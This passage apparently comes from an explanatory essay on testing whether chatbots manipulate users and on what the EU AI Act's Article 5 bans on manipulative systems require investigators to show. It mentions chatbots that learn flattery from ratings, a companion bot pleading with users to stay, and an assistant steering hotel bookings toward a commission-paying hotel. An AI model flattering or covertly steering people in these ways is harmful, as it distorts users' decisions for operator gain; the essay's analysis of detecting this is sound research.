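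For a companion app, the choice could be whether the user opens it on a given day, and the reward could be a conversation she rates as enjoyable. The fixed point for unrewarded days would then be the probability that she opens the app after a long run of conversations she did not enjoy. If that probability rose over several months, she would be wanting the chatbot more without liking it more.

The daily ratings collected by Kirk and colleagues come close to this kind of record, but their participants were paid to talk to the chatbot on a schedule, so returning was hardly a free choice. Each participant also had only about 20 sessions. Ji-An and colleagues needed 350 trials from one mouse, even after using information from other animals. A user making one choice a day would take almost a year to provide that many.

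With a general assistant, the natural choice to record is whether the user accepts a suggestion. The reward is harder to identify because logs rarely record whether the suggestion turned out well. A thumbs-up or thanks could serve as a proxy, but either may reflect the assistant's flattery or the user's politeness. Suggestions also differ, so accepting a restaurant tip and accepting advice to sell shares are not repeats of the same choice.

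A language model could label the choices, but its mistakes would distort the result. If a user accepts 90 per cent of suggestions and a random tenth of the labels are wrong, she will appear to accept 82 per cent. Her estimated preference would then be 1.52 logits instead of 2.20, which is closer to indifference. An update to the labelling model could therefore be mistaken for a change in the users.

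George and colleagues reported results for the method only on simple laboratory tasks, not on chat records. A trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues would be a suitable test bed if participants could come and go freely.

### What Article 5 requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. On 4 February, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the Act's prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only if all of its conditions are met.

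| What an investigator must show | What a test can supply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Matched conversations and counts of tactics | Whether the technique was purposeful |
| The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | A comparison with a holdout | How large a change is "material" |
| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | Whether people reverse their decision once they have the full facts | Whether they would have cared about those facts earlier |
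| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | The difference in decisions between groups | Which individuals the system moved |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Losses recorded among real users and a holdout | Whether small measured harms point to large ones |

Under the guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields summarises them, a subliminal technique can influence people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works or what it does to them. The example is an image that viewers don't consciously see, but the wording is broad and comes close to describing covert steering in general. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay would still be hard to call subliminal, because the user reads it.

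The technique might still be purposefully manipulative. This category covers techniques that are designed to influence or control behaviour or that "objectively aim" to do so. The second phrase could apply to a chatbot that learned to flatter people from training on ratings, even if nobody designed it to, because an investigator could argue that the technique objectively aims at approval. The Commission also suggests that incidental manipulative behaviour may fall outside the category. Evidence that replies change with the operator's incentive, as in the hotel audit, would help show that the behaviour was more than incidental.

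The next condition is easier to meet, because either an objective or an effect is enough. An investigator who can show that a system materially distorted behaviour does not also have to prove that the company wanted this. The Act refers to "a person or a group of persons", which suits evidence from a holdout, since the comparison may show that about 4 bookings in 100 went to Alder because of the commission but can't identify which guests were affected.

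Researchers need separate evidence of impaired judgement, since people also change their decisions when they learn something useful. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the impairment and the resulting decision as linked elements, so the system must cause the decision by impairing judgement. A holdout alone can't show whether a guest booked at Alder because the assistant misled them or because it correctly described the hotel's quiet rooms. Researchers could tell a random half of guests about the commission and the cheaper hotel before they pay. If many then change their booking, the missing information probably mattered.

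A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. EPR, a European network of disability services, lists these as due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Comparing conversations that differ only in the user's age or disability could show whether a system treats these users differently. Loneliness as such is not on the list, though many companion apps appeal to it.

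Significant harm is the hardest condition to establish by experiment, because researchers may not cause it. Spending an extra minute and a half with a chatbot falls far short of it, as does overpaying £15 for a hotel room. An investigator would have to compare debts, injuries or worsening illness among real users with those in a holdout group. The law allows action before the damage is done if significant harm is reasonably likely. But an investigator who relied on laboratory results would then have to infer that users could lose savings from evidence that participants lost bonuses, without an experiment that links the two.
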